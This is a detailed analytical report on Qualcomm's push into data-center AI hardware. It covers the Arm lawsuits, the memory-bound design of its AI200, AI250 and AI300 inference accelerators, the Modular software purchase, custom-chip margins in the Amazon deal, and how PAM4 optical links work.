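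Arm sued Qualcomm in 2022. It argued that Qualcomm had breached Nuvia's license by continuing to use the processor designs and refusing to destroy them, according to Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented Qualcomm. A win for Arm could have stopped Qualcomm from using the technology it had bought Nuvia for.

In December 2024 a Delaware jury found unanimously that Qualcomm had not breached the agreement and that Qualcomm's own license covered its products. The jurors could not agree on whether Nuvia had breached it before ceasing to exist as a company, according to Futurum Group's *Litigation SITREP*. In September 2025 the judge decided that claim in Qualcomm's favor and denied Arm a new trial. Arm said it would appeal, according to heise online's *ARM loses across the board to Qualcomm*.

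Qualcomm had brought its own case against Arm, which went to trial in October 2026. It accused Arm of withholding software patches and the tools that chip designers use to check that a new core follows Arm's rules. On 13 October the jury found that Arm had breached its license agreement with Qualcomm and had intentionally interfered in Qualcomm's business with Meta. The jury awarded $2 in damages and rejected Qualcomm's other four claims, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026).

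The verdict could still be worth much more than $2. Qualcomm says the breach allows it to invoke a clause that would free it from royalties to Arm for five years, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elmarasztalták az Armot a Qualcomm elleni perben* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* reported that the decision is up to the judge. The $1.4 billion projection measured the gain from moving to cheaper license terms, so it doesn't show how much Qualcomm would save if it stopped paying the royalties it still owes under those terms.

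For the data-center business, the more important result is that Qualcomm can keep designing Arm processors, unless Arm wins on appeal. Its license from Arm runs until 2033. Server customers plan several chip generations ahead, so some may want to know what happens after that, particularly because Qualcomm and Arm have spent four years in court.

### Software, orders and time

The Cloud AI 100 was harder to use than a GPU. To run even a small language model on DL2q, a developer following Roy's instructions exports the model to a standard file format, corrects any numbers too large for the chip's arithmetic, and compiles the model into a program for the chip. Before compiling, the developer has to choose how many cores to use and how many requests to process together. Compiling a large model can take hours, Sada and colleagues found, but the compiled program can then be reused on other cards.

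Qualcomm's software also took time to catch up with new models. The launch post listed StarCoder, a model that writes code, as supported, but according to AWS's release notes, the standard DL2q software gained support for it only in an update after 10 January 2024. Developers could get a newer version directly from Qualcomm, but Qualcomm told them in *Getting started on AWS instances* to request access by email, giving their account number and intended use.

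These obstacles matter most to small customers who want to try a new model for an afternoon. A hyperscaler that runs a few models on thousands of chips can spread hours of compiling, or months of engineering, over a huge number of requests. Amazon also has software for its own accelerators, and if Qualcomm builds chips to Amazon's specification, Amazon may be able to use that software and avoid much of the difficulty that DL2q customers faced.

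Qualcomm also has a firmer promise from Amazon than it had from anyone at the Centriq launch. Microsoft and Google praised that chip but didn't announce a purchase. Amazon has committed to an initial purchase and will earn more shares if it buys more. The size of the commitment is undisclosed, which matters because Amazon's last Qualcomm product appears to have been modest.

It is harder to judge whether Qualcomm would persist through several years of weak sales. It kept the Cloud AI 100 going for seven years, but that product shared technology with its phone and car chips and was probably cheap to maintain. Centriq needed heavy spending, and Qualcomm gave it up when shareholders demanded savings. The new program is closer to Centriq in cost. Leaving would hurt Qualcomm more this time, because it is counting on data centers to replace its Apple revenue. But the phone business, which would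 have to cover any losses, is much weaker than it was a year ago.

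## How are Qualcomm's new inference chips meant to work?

Qualcomm designed its new accelerators around memory, because a chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for data. The AI200, due in 2026, carries an unusually large amount of the low-power memory found in phones. The AI250, due to reach its first customers in 2027, will have computing circuits directly under its memory chips, a design Qualcomm calls High Bandwidth Compute (HBC). The reasoning is sound, but nobody outside Qualcomm has published a test of HBC.

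### Prefill, decode and the memory limit

A language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which the chip stores in the KV cache. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. It compares each new token with the stored keys to find the relevant earlier text, then combines the matching values. The cache saves the chip from recalculating the keys and values of all the earlier tokens each time, but it grows with the text.

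Prefill depends mostly on how fast a chip can calculate, since the chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens. In decode, it fetches the same parameter to work on a single token. The second part of Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* (2026) puts the work at one or two arithmetic operations per byte fetched when a chip serves few users. Memory therefore sets a ceiling on decode:

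*Tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read each second. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of it for every token. Nvidia's B200, an accelerator announced in 2024, reads 8 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 114 tokens a second for one user (8,000 ÷ 70). Reading the model once takes 8.75 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each token, at two operations per parameter, would take about 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed, so a faster processor would barely help.

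Engineers can raise this limit by reading fewer bytes per token. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all while reading its parameters only once. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. The operator still has to keep all of them in memory, so such models need a lot of memory capacity relative to bandwidth. An operator can also split a model across several accelerators to combine their bandwidth, though the chips then have to exchange results at every layer.

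### What batching changes

Batching makes inference far cheaper by letting many users share each reading of the parameters. It doesn't reduce KV cache reads, because each person's conversation is different and the chip has to read every cache separately.

The size of the cache depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, or about 164,000 per token in all. At one byte per number, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and 16.4 gigabytes for 100,000. The table applies the formula to a B200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory.

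| Users at once | Tokens of text per user | Data read per step | Most tokens per second, each user | Most tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 71 GB | 112 | 112 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 112 GB | 71 | 2,290 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 86 GB | 93 | 93 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 185 GB | 43 | 300 |

When conversations are short, the chip produces about 20 times as much output for 32 users as for one, and each user waits only a little longer. Only seven users fit in memory when conversations are long, and their caches already account for most of the data the chip reads. AI agents tend to build up long texts as they read documents and record their steps, so they need memory that is both larger and faster. Most existing designs increase capacity at the expense of speed, or speed at the expense of capacity.

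### SRAM, HBM and phone memory

The fastest option is to keep the model in the processor's own SRAM, but each chip can hold very little data. Groq's first inference chip had 230 megabytes of SRAM, so an operator would need more than 300 chips to hold a 70-gigabyte model, even without room for KV caches. The chips also have to pass results to one another over a network.

Most leading accelerators use HBM, which is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Each stack of the newest kind has a 2,048-bit connection and delivers about 2 terabytes a second, according to the first part of Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* (2026). To fit that many wires between the memory and the processor, manufacturers mount both on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. This packaging is expensive and in short supply.

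Qualcomm chose LPDDR for the AI200, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which costs less per gigabyte than HBM. Qualcomm's *AI200* lists 768 gigabytes per card, four times the memory of a B200, and 56 cards in a rack that draws 140 kilowatts. The rack's total bandwidth is 414 terabytes a second, or 7.4 per card, which is close to the B200's and about 13 times that of the older Cloud AI 100 Ultra. At a typical LPDDR5X speed of 9.6 gigabits a second per wire, that bandwidth would take more than 6,000 data wires per card, so Qualcomm seems to have made up for slow memory with an extremely wide connection.

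The AI200 generates tokens slowly when its memory is full. The card needs a tenth of a second to read all 768 gigabytes, so a model and caches that filled the memory would limit each user to fewer than 10 tokens a second. A B200 can read its smaller memory 42 times a second. The AI200 is therefore best for mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but read only part of it for each token, and for users who can tolerate slower answers.

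In March Qualcomm (2026) advertised a demonstration of a 350-billion-parameter model running on one AI200 card, but did not give its speed. If each parameter took one byte and the card had to read all of them for every token, it could produce at most 21 tokens a second for one user. The demonstration is good evidence that one card can hold a model this large, but that would be useful mainly if the speed were acceptable.

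### How HBC works

HBC bonds a computing chip to the underside of a stack of LPDDR memory. The chip can then use the very high bandwidth inside the stack, which would be impractical to provide to a processor elsewhere on the card.

Decode mostly consists of multiplying a short list of numbers by a large table of parameters. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns takes up 67 megabytes at one byte per number, while the input list and the result take up about 8 kilobytes each. With HBM, the whole table has to move to the processor, whereas with HBC the processor would send the list to the memory stack and get the result back. This would move about 4,000 times less data between the chips, or 128 times less for a batch of 32 users.

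Qualcomm itself claims only "several times" more useful work for each byte that leaves the memory. It gives no calculation, so the difference could reflect caution or mean that a fair amount of data still has to leave the stack.

The main processor is still needed alongside HBC. Qualcomm's *The next frontier in AI inference infrastructure* (2026) assigns complex and changeable work to the accelerator, and operations that need a lot of data but little arithmetic to HBC. According to the article, the chip under the memory could range from fixed-function circuits to a full processor. Fixed circuits would use less power, but they might be useless for a future model that works differently.

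Newer HBM also has a logic chip at the bottom of each stack, which memory makers can now tailor to a customer. Qualcomm argues that this "custom HBM" is different because data still has to leave the stack to be processed. That is true if the bottom chip only controls the flow of data. But a memory maker could also add circuits that do arithmetic, so Qualcomm's lead would depend on how well it builds HBC and how quickly others follow.

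Moving data shorter distances saves energy, because sending a number to another chip can use far more energy than the calculation done with it. HBC also needs no interposer. It sits on an organic substrate, the standard base for a packaged chip, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory*. Qualcomm would therefore not have to compete with Nvidia for the most advanced packaging.

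HBC cannot reduce the energy needed to read the memory cells themselves, so the AI250's specifications are hard to meet. Qualcomm's *AI250* lists an effective bandwidth of 7,455 terabytes a second for a 140-kilowatt rack. To run at that speed within its power limit, the rack could use no more than 2.35 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, including the arithmetic, networking and everything else inside. According to Nvidia researchers, the HBM2 of 2017 used about 4 picojoules per bit for the memory alone. A much shorter data path may make Qualcomm's figure achievable, but with little margin.

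### Where HBC may fall short

In June, Pialis told investors that HBC has all the performance advantages of SRAM with the capacity of HBM stacks (Qualcomm). In July, Qualcomm engineering executive Rashid Attar conceded in the company's comparison of memory types that SRAM can equal or beat HBC on part of the work. SRAM does best in the feed-forward layers, which apply fixed parameters, when a chip serves few users and each wants a fast reply. Attar expects HBC to outperform SRAM in attention, the part of the model that reads the KV cache, and argues that attention's share of the work is growing as texts get longer.

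The trend favors Qualcomm, although model designers are also working to shrink the cache. DeepSeek, for example, compresses it heavily. If others do the same, attention will take less of each chip's time than Attar expects.

Large batches could be a bigger problem. A batch lets the chip reuse each parameter it reads, but the chip must do more arithmetic per byte. An AI250 card reading parameters at 133 terabytes a second would need to do about 270 trillion operations a second to serve one user and 8,500 trillion to serve 32. The second figure is nearly twice the B200's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The AI250's published specifications don't include its arithmetic speed. Unless the circuits under the memory are very powerful, the card can use its full bandwidth only with small batches or when it is mostly reading caches.

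More arithmetic also produces more heat under the memory. DRAM stores data as electric charges that leak faster as the temperature rises, so refreshing them takes more time and energy when the memory is hot. The stack may also block heat flowing from the computing chip to the cooler. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) nevertheless lists lower temperatures as one benefit of Qualcomm's planned method of bonding the chips.

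That method, wafer-to-wafer bonding, joins whole wafers before the chips are cut apart. It allows very dense connections, but the manufacturer can't pick out the working chips first. If a stack had eight memory layers and one computing layer, and 95% of the chips on each wafer worked, only 63% of the stacks would be free of faults. Spare circuits can make many of the others usable. In *Qualcomm targets AI data centers*, Jon Peddie Research expects chip designers to want details on heat, yield and repair, and on which memory companies will support the design.

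Qualcomm has not named its memory supplier for HBC. The memory companies Micron, Nanya and SK hynix America were among the more than 35 companies that endorsed the Dragonfly plans in June, but their endorsements do not commit them to supply it. Using LPDDR avoids the shortage of HBM but not the wider shortage of DRAM. One AI250 rack holds 43 terabytes of memory, as much as about 3,600 phones with 12 gigabytes each. If Qualcomm sells many racks, it will add to the memory demand that is hurting its phone customers.

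### From the AI200 to the AI300

At its Investor Day in June, Qualcomm (2026) promised a new accelerator every year. The table compares the cards with the B200. Its last two columns show upper limits calculated from bandwidth alone.

| Card | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth per second | Most tokens per second, one user, 70 GB model | Full readings of memory per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud AI 100 Ultra | LPDDR4X | 128 GB | 0.55 TB | 8 | 4 |
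| Nvidia B200 | HBM3E | 192 GB | 8 TB | 114 | 42 |
| AI200 | LPDDR5X | 768 GB | 7.4 TB | 106 | 10 |
| AI250 | HBC, first generation | 768 GB | 133 TB | 1,900 | 173 |
| AI300 | HBC, second generation | Not given per card | About 400 TB | 5,700 | Not known |

For the HBC cards, "effective" bandwidth means the speed at which the circuits under the memory can read it. The main processor presumably reads the memory much more slowly, and Qualcomm does not list the main processor's read speed for the AI250.

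Memory bandwidth alone will not get a real system to 1,900 tokens a second on this model. At that rate, the card would have about 6.6 microseconds for each of the model's 80 layers to read the parameters, combine partial results from several memory stacks and complete any steps that run on the main processor. Small delays that don't matter on a B200 would take up much of that time.

Higher bandwidth also explains why Qualcomm says the AI250 can handle texts of a million tokens and the AI200 only 128,000, though both have the same memory capacity. With Llama 3.3 70B, the KV cache for a million tokens would take up 164 gigabytes. An AI200 card would need 22 milliseconds to read it for each new token, while an AI250 card would need just over one.

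Some of the capacity claims depend on compression. Qualcomm says a server with just over 6 terabytes of HBC memory, which implies eight AI250 cards, can hold a model with more than 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would need more than 10 terabytes. At half a byte, it would fit and leave about 1 terabyte for all users' caches. Qualcomm also gives two different capacities for a full rack. The product pages for the AI200 and AI250 list 43 terabytes, which matches 56 cards of 768 gigabytes, but Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale* gives 38.6 terabytes for both without explaining the difference.

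The AI300 should have three times the AI250's memory capacity and bandwidth per rack. Fast links will connect all the accelerators in a rack directly to each other, so operators can spread a model over many cards with less delay. Qualcomm's *AI300* says the company also plans complete systems that run prefill and decode on separate hardware, which may include other companies' chips. A data center could then keep its Nvidia GPUs for prefill and add Qualcomm cards for decode. This would be easier to sell than replacing the GPUs, and would suit HBC, which does little for prefill. ABI Research's *Qualcomm Challenges HBM Dependence in AI Inference* similarly argues that HBC can succeed without replacing HBM everywhere.

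The AI250 has probably slipped by a few months since Qualcomm announced it in October 2025. At the time, SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm’s AI200 turns up the heat on Nvidia* (2025) reported that the AI200 would ship in 2026 and the AI250 in 2027, while Converge Digest's *Qualcomm Expands Data Center AI Portfolio* gave early 2027 for the AI250. Qualcomm now expects commercial sampling of the AI250 in mid-2027. Sampling means sending early chips to customers for testing, and volume sales usually begin months later. Qualcomm could still meet the looser 2027 target, but only late in the year. The AI300 is due to begin sampling in 2028.

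Qualcomm has raised its performance target over the same period. NAND Research's *Qualcomm AI200 & AI250* reported that in 2025 the company promised more than 10 times the effective bandwidth of conventional designs. Qualcomm now promises 18 times the effective bandwidth of the AI200. The rack's power fell from 160 to 140 kilowatts.

### What Qualcomm's efficiency figures compare

Qualcomm promotes HBC with three ratios, all of them its own estimates:

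| Claim | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 times the performance per watt | GPU-based designs | Memory bandwidth per watt per card, or decode speed on "select models" |
| 6 times the bandwidth per watt | HBM | Published specifications of competing products, per card |
| 200 times the capacity per watt | SRAM | Published specifications of competing products, per rack |

Qualcomm uses the first claim in two ways. The June announcement and the AI250's product page base the range of 4 to 8 times on memory bandwidth. Qualcomm's general page about accelerators applies "up to 8 times" to tokens per second per watt, based on decode performance for models it does not name. More bandwidth per watt doesn't guarantee a proportional increase in tokens, so a buyer would need separate evidence for the second version.

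The claim of 6 times HBM's bandwidth per watt is consistent with the published specifications. An AI250 card's share of the rack's power is 2.5 kilowatts, which gives 53 gigabytes a second per watt. That is about 6.7 times the figure for Nvidia's B200, which draws 1 kilowatt and provides 8 gigabytes a second per watt. But the AI250 will also have to compete with Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU, which reads 22 terabytes a second, nearly three times as much as the B200. Qualcomm's advantage will shrink unless Rubin's power use has risen by the same proportion.

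The comparison with SRAM is less informative. SRAM's main weakness is its small capacity, so almost any DRAM would compare well with it. The AI200 doesn't use HBC, but it has the same listed capacity and power per rack as the AI250, so it would beat SRAM by the same 200 times.

Counterpoint Research noted in August that nobody had independently benchmarked HBC. The best published evidence comes from related designs. In 2021 Samsung engineers reported building an HBM chip with simple arithmetic circuits inside its memory layers and connecting it to an unmodified commercial processor. Neural-network operations limited by memory ran 11.2 times faster, but complete applications ran only 3.5 times faster because the new circuits did not speed up the rest of the work. The system's energy efficiency improved 3.2-fold.

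Samsung's results support the idea and suggest how far the gains may shrink in practice. If memory-bound work took up 90% of decode time on an AI200 and HBC made that part 18 times faster, decoding as a whole would run 6.7 times faster. Samsung had to build its circuits with a process designed for memory. Qualcomm may do better because it puts the arithmetic on a separate chip, which a foundry can make with a process suited to fast logic.

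### The C1000 server processor

Qualcomm's fourth new product is a general-purpose processor, the Dragonfly C1000. An AI agent often has to run code, search a database or open a web page between its calls to the model, and general-purpose processors do that work. Others prepare data for the accelerators and coordinate the accelerators' work. Qualcomm plans one version of the C1000 for each of these jobs and a third for conventional cloud computing.

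The C1000 will have more than 250 of Qualcomm's Oryon cores, which grew out of the Nuvia purchase and will run at over 5 gigahertz. Qualcomm will assemble the processor from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that are joined in one package and are easier to make without defects than a large chip. It will use low-power memory and exchange more than 2 terabytes of data a second with accelerators, storage and other devices. Buyers will be able to attach HBC to it and run some AI models without a separate accelerator.

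Pialis said the cores would run more than 30% faster than any competitor's. But AMD introduced a 64-core server processor in 2024 that could reach 5 gigahertz. The claim may still hold for processors with hundreds of cores, which usually run more slowly to limit heat, and 250 cores at that speed would be impressive.

Qualcomm also estimates, based on existing benchmarks and specifications, that the C1000 will deliver more than twice the performance per watt of the latest server processors. The C1000 will not enter production until the second half of 2028, according to Qualcomm (2026), so its competitors will be processors that don't yet appear in those benchmarks.

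### Modular and Nvidia's software

Nvidia's hold on AI owes much to CUDA, the software platform it has developed since 2007. To run a model, an accelerator needs kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers have written and tuned CUDA kernels for almost every operation in use. A rival chip needs its own kernels, and a missing or slow one can cancel the advantage of better hardware.

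Qualcomm bought Modular to address this. The startup cost $3.9 billion, according to HotHardware's *Qualcomm Lands Meta As Major Launch Partner*, nearly three times what Qualcomm paid for Nuvia. Qualcomm completed the purchase on 29 July (Qualcomm, 2026). Modular's founders are Tim Davis, who worked on AI infrastructure at Google, and Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler tools.

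Modular's two main products are Mojo and MAX. Mojo is a programming language that resembles Python, the usual language of AI research, but gives engineers enough control over the hardware to write fast kernels. They can use it to program chips from different makers, whereas CUDA is for Nvidia's chips. MAX works at a higher level, loading a trained model, preparing it for the available chips and handling users' requests. Its competitors include Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Davis told investors that Modular's software ran inference up to 50% faster on other companies' hardware, but that is a best-case figure, and he didn't identify the software he was comparing it with in the speech.

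Developers can adopt Modular's software before they buy anything from Qualcomm, which is the strongest reason to expect Modular to help. A company could use MAX on its existing GPUs, then move some of the work to AI250 cards without rebuilding its whole system. Inference is also easier to move than training, because an operator may run the same few models for months and its customers see only the answers. Many developers already work in PyTorch, an open framework that can run on several kinds of accelerator, and never write a CUDA kernel themselves.

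That last point also weakens the case for Modular. Developers who rely on PyTorch and free serving programs such as vLLM already have some choice of hardware, so they may see little reason to learn Mojo. Code that runs on every chip may also run slowly on some of them. For HBC, the software must determine which operations to perform under the memory, then place each parameter and KV cache in the right stack. Programs written for GPUs have never needed to do this, so someone has to write that software for Qualcomm's design.

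Modular's neutrality may be the hardest thing to preserve. According to StorageReview's *Qualcomm Unveils Dragonfly Data Center Roadmap*, Qualcomm describes its developer community as open and vendor-neutral. But Nvidia and AMD now have less reason to share details of unreleased chips with Modular, because a competitor owns it. Qualcomm would also be tempted to put its own accelerators first. If MAX fell behind on Nvidia hardware, developers would stop using it there, and Qualcomm would lose the easy route to new customers that made Modular worth buying.

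Hyperscalers can afford to write their own software, so Modular matters more for the smaller cloud companies and businesses that Qualcomm hopes will buy its standard cards. Those customers need software that works as soon as the hardware arrives. The AI250 will be the first real test of whether Modular can provide that software for HBC.

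## What goes into a custom chip and an optical link, and what does Qualcomm supply?

Qualcomm can do almost every job in producing a custom chip except manufacture it, but it has not announced which of these jobs it will do for Amazon. The first chip is probably Amazon's own design, with Qualcomm contributing some circuits and managing production. Qualcomm would earn much less from this work than from selling a chip built on its own technology. For the optical links, Qualcomm will supply the SerDes and optical DSPs. It expanded its business in these parts by buying Alphawave.

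### From specification to finished chip

A custom chip starts as a specification of the work it must do, how fast it must run and how much power it may use. Engineers then write the logic design, which is code that describes what the circuits do at each tick of the chip's clock. They often spend longer checking this code in simulation than writing it, because a mistake found after manufacturing can delay the chip by months.

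In physical design, engineers use software to place billions of transistors and route the wires between them so that every signal arrives before the next tick of the chip's clock. At 2 gigahertz, ticks are half a nanosecond apart. Many customers write their own logic but hire a supplier for this step, which requires experience with a particular foundry's process.

Almost every company that designs a chip licenses ready-made blocks for standard jobs, such as connecting to memory. It pays a fee up front and often a royalty on each chip. If it builds the chip from chiplets, it can design the computing piece itself and buy the networking piece, then replace only the computing piece in the next generation.

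Tape-out is when engineers send the finished layout to the foundry. The foundry then makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing circuits onto wafers. A set can cost tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced processes. Processing the wafers then takes months. Most companies test the first chips before ordering large volumes, but Amon said at Qualcomm's Investor Day that the company sometimes starts volume production as soon as the masks are ready. This can save months, but it wastes a lot of wafers if the design doesn't work.

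Contractors then test the chips, package the ones that work, and test them again. The chips are often packaged together with their memory. Qualcomm had taped out its first HBC chip by late July 2026 and plans to launch it in mid-2027, according to LSEG's transcript of the July call. So the steps after tape-out can take about a year.

| Step | Who may do it | Usual payment |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Customer, sometimes with the supplier's help | None, or an engineering fee |
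| Logic design and checking | Customer, supplier or both | Engineering fee |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Specialists such as Arm or Alphawave | License fee, often with a royalty per chip |
| Physical design | Often the supplier | Engineering fee |
| Masks and wafers | Foundry | Price per mask set and per wafer |
| Packaging and testing | Foundry or contractor | Price per chip |
| Managing production | Supplier or customer | Supplier's margin on each chip |

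### Why custom work earns less

The seller of a merchant chip pays for its development and loses that money if nobody buys it. If the chip succeeds, the seller can charge what the chip is worth to customers, which may be many times its manufacturing cost. A custom supplier takes less risk because the customer usually pays for much of the engineering. But the customer knows roughly what the chip costs to make and can ask other suppliers to bid for the next generation.

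A custom supplier's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, also depends on what it buys for the customer. Suppose a chip costs $2,000 to make and the supplier charges $3,000, for a margin of 33%. If the supplier also buys $1,500 of memory and passes it on at cost, it still earns $1,000 but its margin falls to 22%. If the customer instead buys the wafers and memory itself and pays the supplier only for design work and licensed blocks, the supplier has much less revenue but a higher margin.

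Palkhiwala became less optimistic about gross margins on custom chips over the summer. In June he expected them to be slightly below Qualcomm's overall gross margin. Five weeks later he told analysts they would be "significantly lower" than the chip business's usual 48% to 50%, and would reduce that business's average by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

This implies a gross margin of about 30% on custom chips. If they bring in $4 billion of $40 billion in chip revenue in fiscal 2027, a reduction of 1.5 to 2 points in the overall margin equals $600 million to $800 million in gross profit. On $4 billion of sales, that puts the custom-chip margin 15 to 20 points below the usual one, at 29% to 34%.

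In June Palkhiwala also said that custom chips would raise Qualcomm's operating margin, which is gross margin minus research, sales and administrative costs. That looks difficult with a gross margin near 30%. Qualcomm's chip business had a pre-tax margin of 26% in the June quarter. Custom chips would beat that only if those costs stayed below about 3% to 8% of sales, which would require customers to pay for nearly all the engineering.

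Qualcomm could earn more by raising its yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 large chips. If half of them work, each good chip costs $667, but if 70% work, it costs $476. A supplier paid a fixed price per working chip keeps the savings, but if the customer pays by the wafer, the savings go to the customer. Pialis told investors that Qualcomm improves its customers' yield, but he did not explain who benefits under their contracts.

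Qualcomm can also charge more for technology that customers can't easily get elsewhere. Pialis said suppliers win custom business through the circuit designs they own, and he listed HBC and Qualcomm's processors among the designs on offer. The more of these designs Amazon uses, the more the economics will resemble those of a merchant chip.

### Whose design is the Amazon chip?

"Customized silicon" could mean two different arrangements. Amazon could control the architecture, as it does with its Trainium accelerators, and hire Qualcomm for circuit blocks, physical design and production. Or Qualcomm could adapt its own HBC accelerator for Amazon, perhaps by changing the amount of memory or the network connections.

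The wording of the September release is weak evidence that Amazon is designing the chip. Qualcomm wrote that the collaboration would "enable customized silicon at scale", which sounds more like helping with a chip than selling one. The release did not mention HBC or Dragonfly, which Qualcomm had promoted heavily 11 weeks earlier, but Amazon may just have wanted to keep the details private. Qualcomm also cited its skill in power-efficient processing and the growing demand for memory bandwidth. That would fit an HBC product, but Qualcomm uses similar phrases in much of its marketing.

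The warrant filing leaves open whether Amazon is buying Qualcomm accelerators or getting Qualcomm's help with its own chip, because payments for systems and for manufacturing services both count toward vesting, according to CircleID's *Amazon Taps Qualcomm for AI Chips and Optical Data Center Networking*. Manufacturing services would be an odd item if Amazon were only buying accelerators, because the price of a finished chip includes its manufacture, and systems would be odd if Qualcomm were only helping with an Amazon chip. The companies probably wrote a broad list to cover anything Amazon might buy over ten years.

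The timing is better evidence. In April Qualcomm (2026) reported that a custom-silicon project with a leading hyperscaler was on track. In June Pialis said the company had won two large hyperscaler deals in his first six months. By late July Qualcomm had purchase orders from both customers and had started producing wafers, with first revenue due in the December quarter.

A large custom chip usually takes two years or more to go from specification to volume production, so two deals won in the first half of 2026 could hardly produce revenue by December unless the designs were already well advanced. Amon said that many custom chips already contained Alphawave's circuits when Qualcomm bought the company, so Qualcomm may have taken on more of the work for existing customers. Neither chip can be an HBC accelerator, because Qualcomm had only just taped out its first HBC chip when wafer production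 for the two customers was already under way.

This helps explain the Amazon deal only if Amazon is one of the two customers, which Qualcomm has not confirmed. According to Huxiu's *抱上亚马逊大腿，高通AI第二曲线“稳了”？* (2026), a Chinese analysis, investors largely assumed it was. Huxiu also doesn't expect Qualcomm's fully custom chips until 2028, which would fit Qualcomm having a more limited role in the first generation. If Amazon isn't one of the two, its first Qualcomm chip will probably arrive later and could use HBC.

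Wheatley (2026) reported in *The chips are down* that, on Qualcomm's 4 November results call, Amon announced a recent deal to supply optical connectivity chips to an unnamed global hyperscaler. The customer could be Amazon, but Qualcomm had already named Amazon when it announced their optical deal in September, so another customer seems at least as likely.

Amazon could also combine the two approaches by designing the processor and licensing HBC as one part of it. A multi-generation deal gives Amazon time to test HBC in working silicon first. This arrangement would be much better for Qualcomm than physical design and production work, which Amazon could give to another supplier in a later generation. To move a chip designed around HBC to another supplier, Amazon would have to redesign the chip's memory system.

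### How eight lanes make 1.6 terabits

Inside a processor, data moves along many parallel wires at moderate speed. Moving 200 gigabits a second this way takes 200 wires that each carry one gigabit a second. Running that many wires out of the chip for every connection would be impractical, so a SerDes sends the data as one very fast stream.

Older links send one bit at a time by switching between two signal levels. PAM4, short for four-level pulse amplitude modulation, uses four. Each pulse, or symbol, therefore carries two bits:

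*Bits per second = symbols per second × log₂(number of levels)*

The four levels, from lowest to highest, stand for 00, 01, 11 and 10. Neighboring levels differ by one bit, so a receiver that mistakes a level for its neighbor gets only one bit wrong.

PAM4 doubles the data rate without requiring faster pulses, but makes the signal harder to read. The range that used to hold one gap between signal levels now holds three, so each gap is a third as wide and much less noise can cause an error. At 106 billion symbols a second, each pulse also lasts only about 9 trillionths of a second, during which light travels about 2 millimeters through the fiber.

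The optical DSP deals with the errors that result. Other parts of the optical module turn electrical signals into light, with a laser producing the light and a modulator varying its brightness. Deutscher (2026), in *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal with Amazon*, mistakenly describes the DSP as the chip that does this. The DSP prepares the signal for the laser and modulator and, at the other end, cleans up the signal from the light detector. Pulses spread out and overlap on the way, and the DSP estimates this overlap and subtracts it.

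A link can also use forward error correction, in which the sender adds extra information that lets the receiver repair damaged data. A common Ethernet code adds 30 check blocks to every 514 blocks of data, which increases the amount sent by almost 6%, and can repair up to 15 bad blocks. With a little more overhead, a lane carrying 200 gigabits of data a second has to send about 212 gigabits a second. Engineers call the SerDes for such lanes "224-gigabit" circuits after their top speed, which is somewhat higher than the lanes need.

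A 1.6-terabit module has eight 200-gigabit lanes in each direction. The lanes can use separate fibers or different colors of light in the same fiber. Doubling the speed of each lane would give a 3.2-terabit module with the same number of lanes, which is why Qualcomm is developing 448-gigabit SerDes.

### What links inside and between racks need

Even a 1.6-terabit link is slow compared with memory. It carries 200 gigabytes a second, one-fortieth of the speed at which an Nvidia B200 reads its own memory. Designers therefore try to keep data close to the processor that needs it and use different links for different distances.

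| Connection | Typical distance | Usual medium | What Qualcomm offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chiplets | Millimeters | Wiring inside the package | Die-to-die circuits |
| Within a rack | Up to a few meters | Copper | SerDes and electrical DSPs |
| Between racks | Tens to hundreds of meters | Fiber | SerDes and optical DSPs |
| Between buildings | Kilometers | Fiber | Longer-range optical DSPs |

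Links within a rack need very short delays because accelerators that share a model exchange results at every layer. A signal takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a meter, so a round trip takes 20 nanoseconds between cards 2 meters apart and 1 microsecond between racks 100 meters apart. At its theoretical limit, an AI250 card would have only 6.6 microseconds for each layer, so it would not have time for many round trips between racks that far apart.

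Copper is cheap and reliable over short distances, but at 200 gigabits per second per lane, a plain copper cable works for only a meter or so. Electrical DSPs in the ends of the cable can extend this to a few meters by restoring the signal. Beyond that, operators generally need fiber.

Links between racks can tolerate more delay than links within a rack, but they often have to move large amounts of data. If one rack handles prefill and another handles decode, the first has to send the KV cache to the second. A 1.6-terabit link can send Llama 3.3 70B's 16.4-gigabyte cache for a 100,000-token text in 82 milliseconds, and an 800-gigabit link would take 164 milliseconds. The user waits for this transfer only once, while delays within a rack add up with every token.

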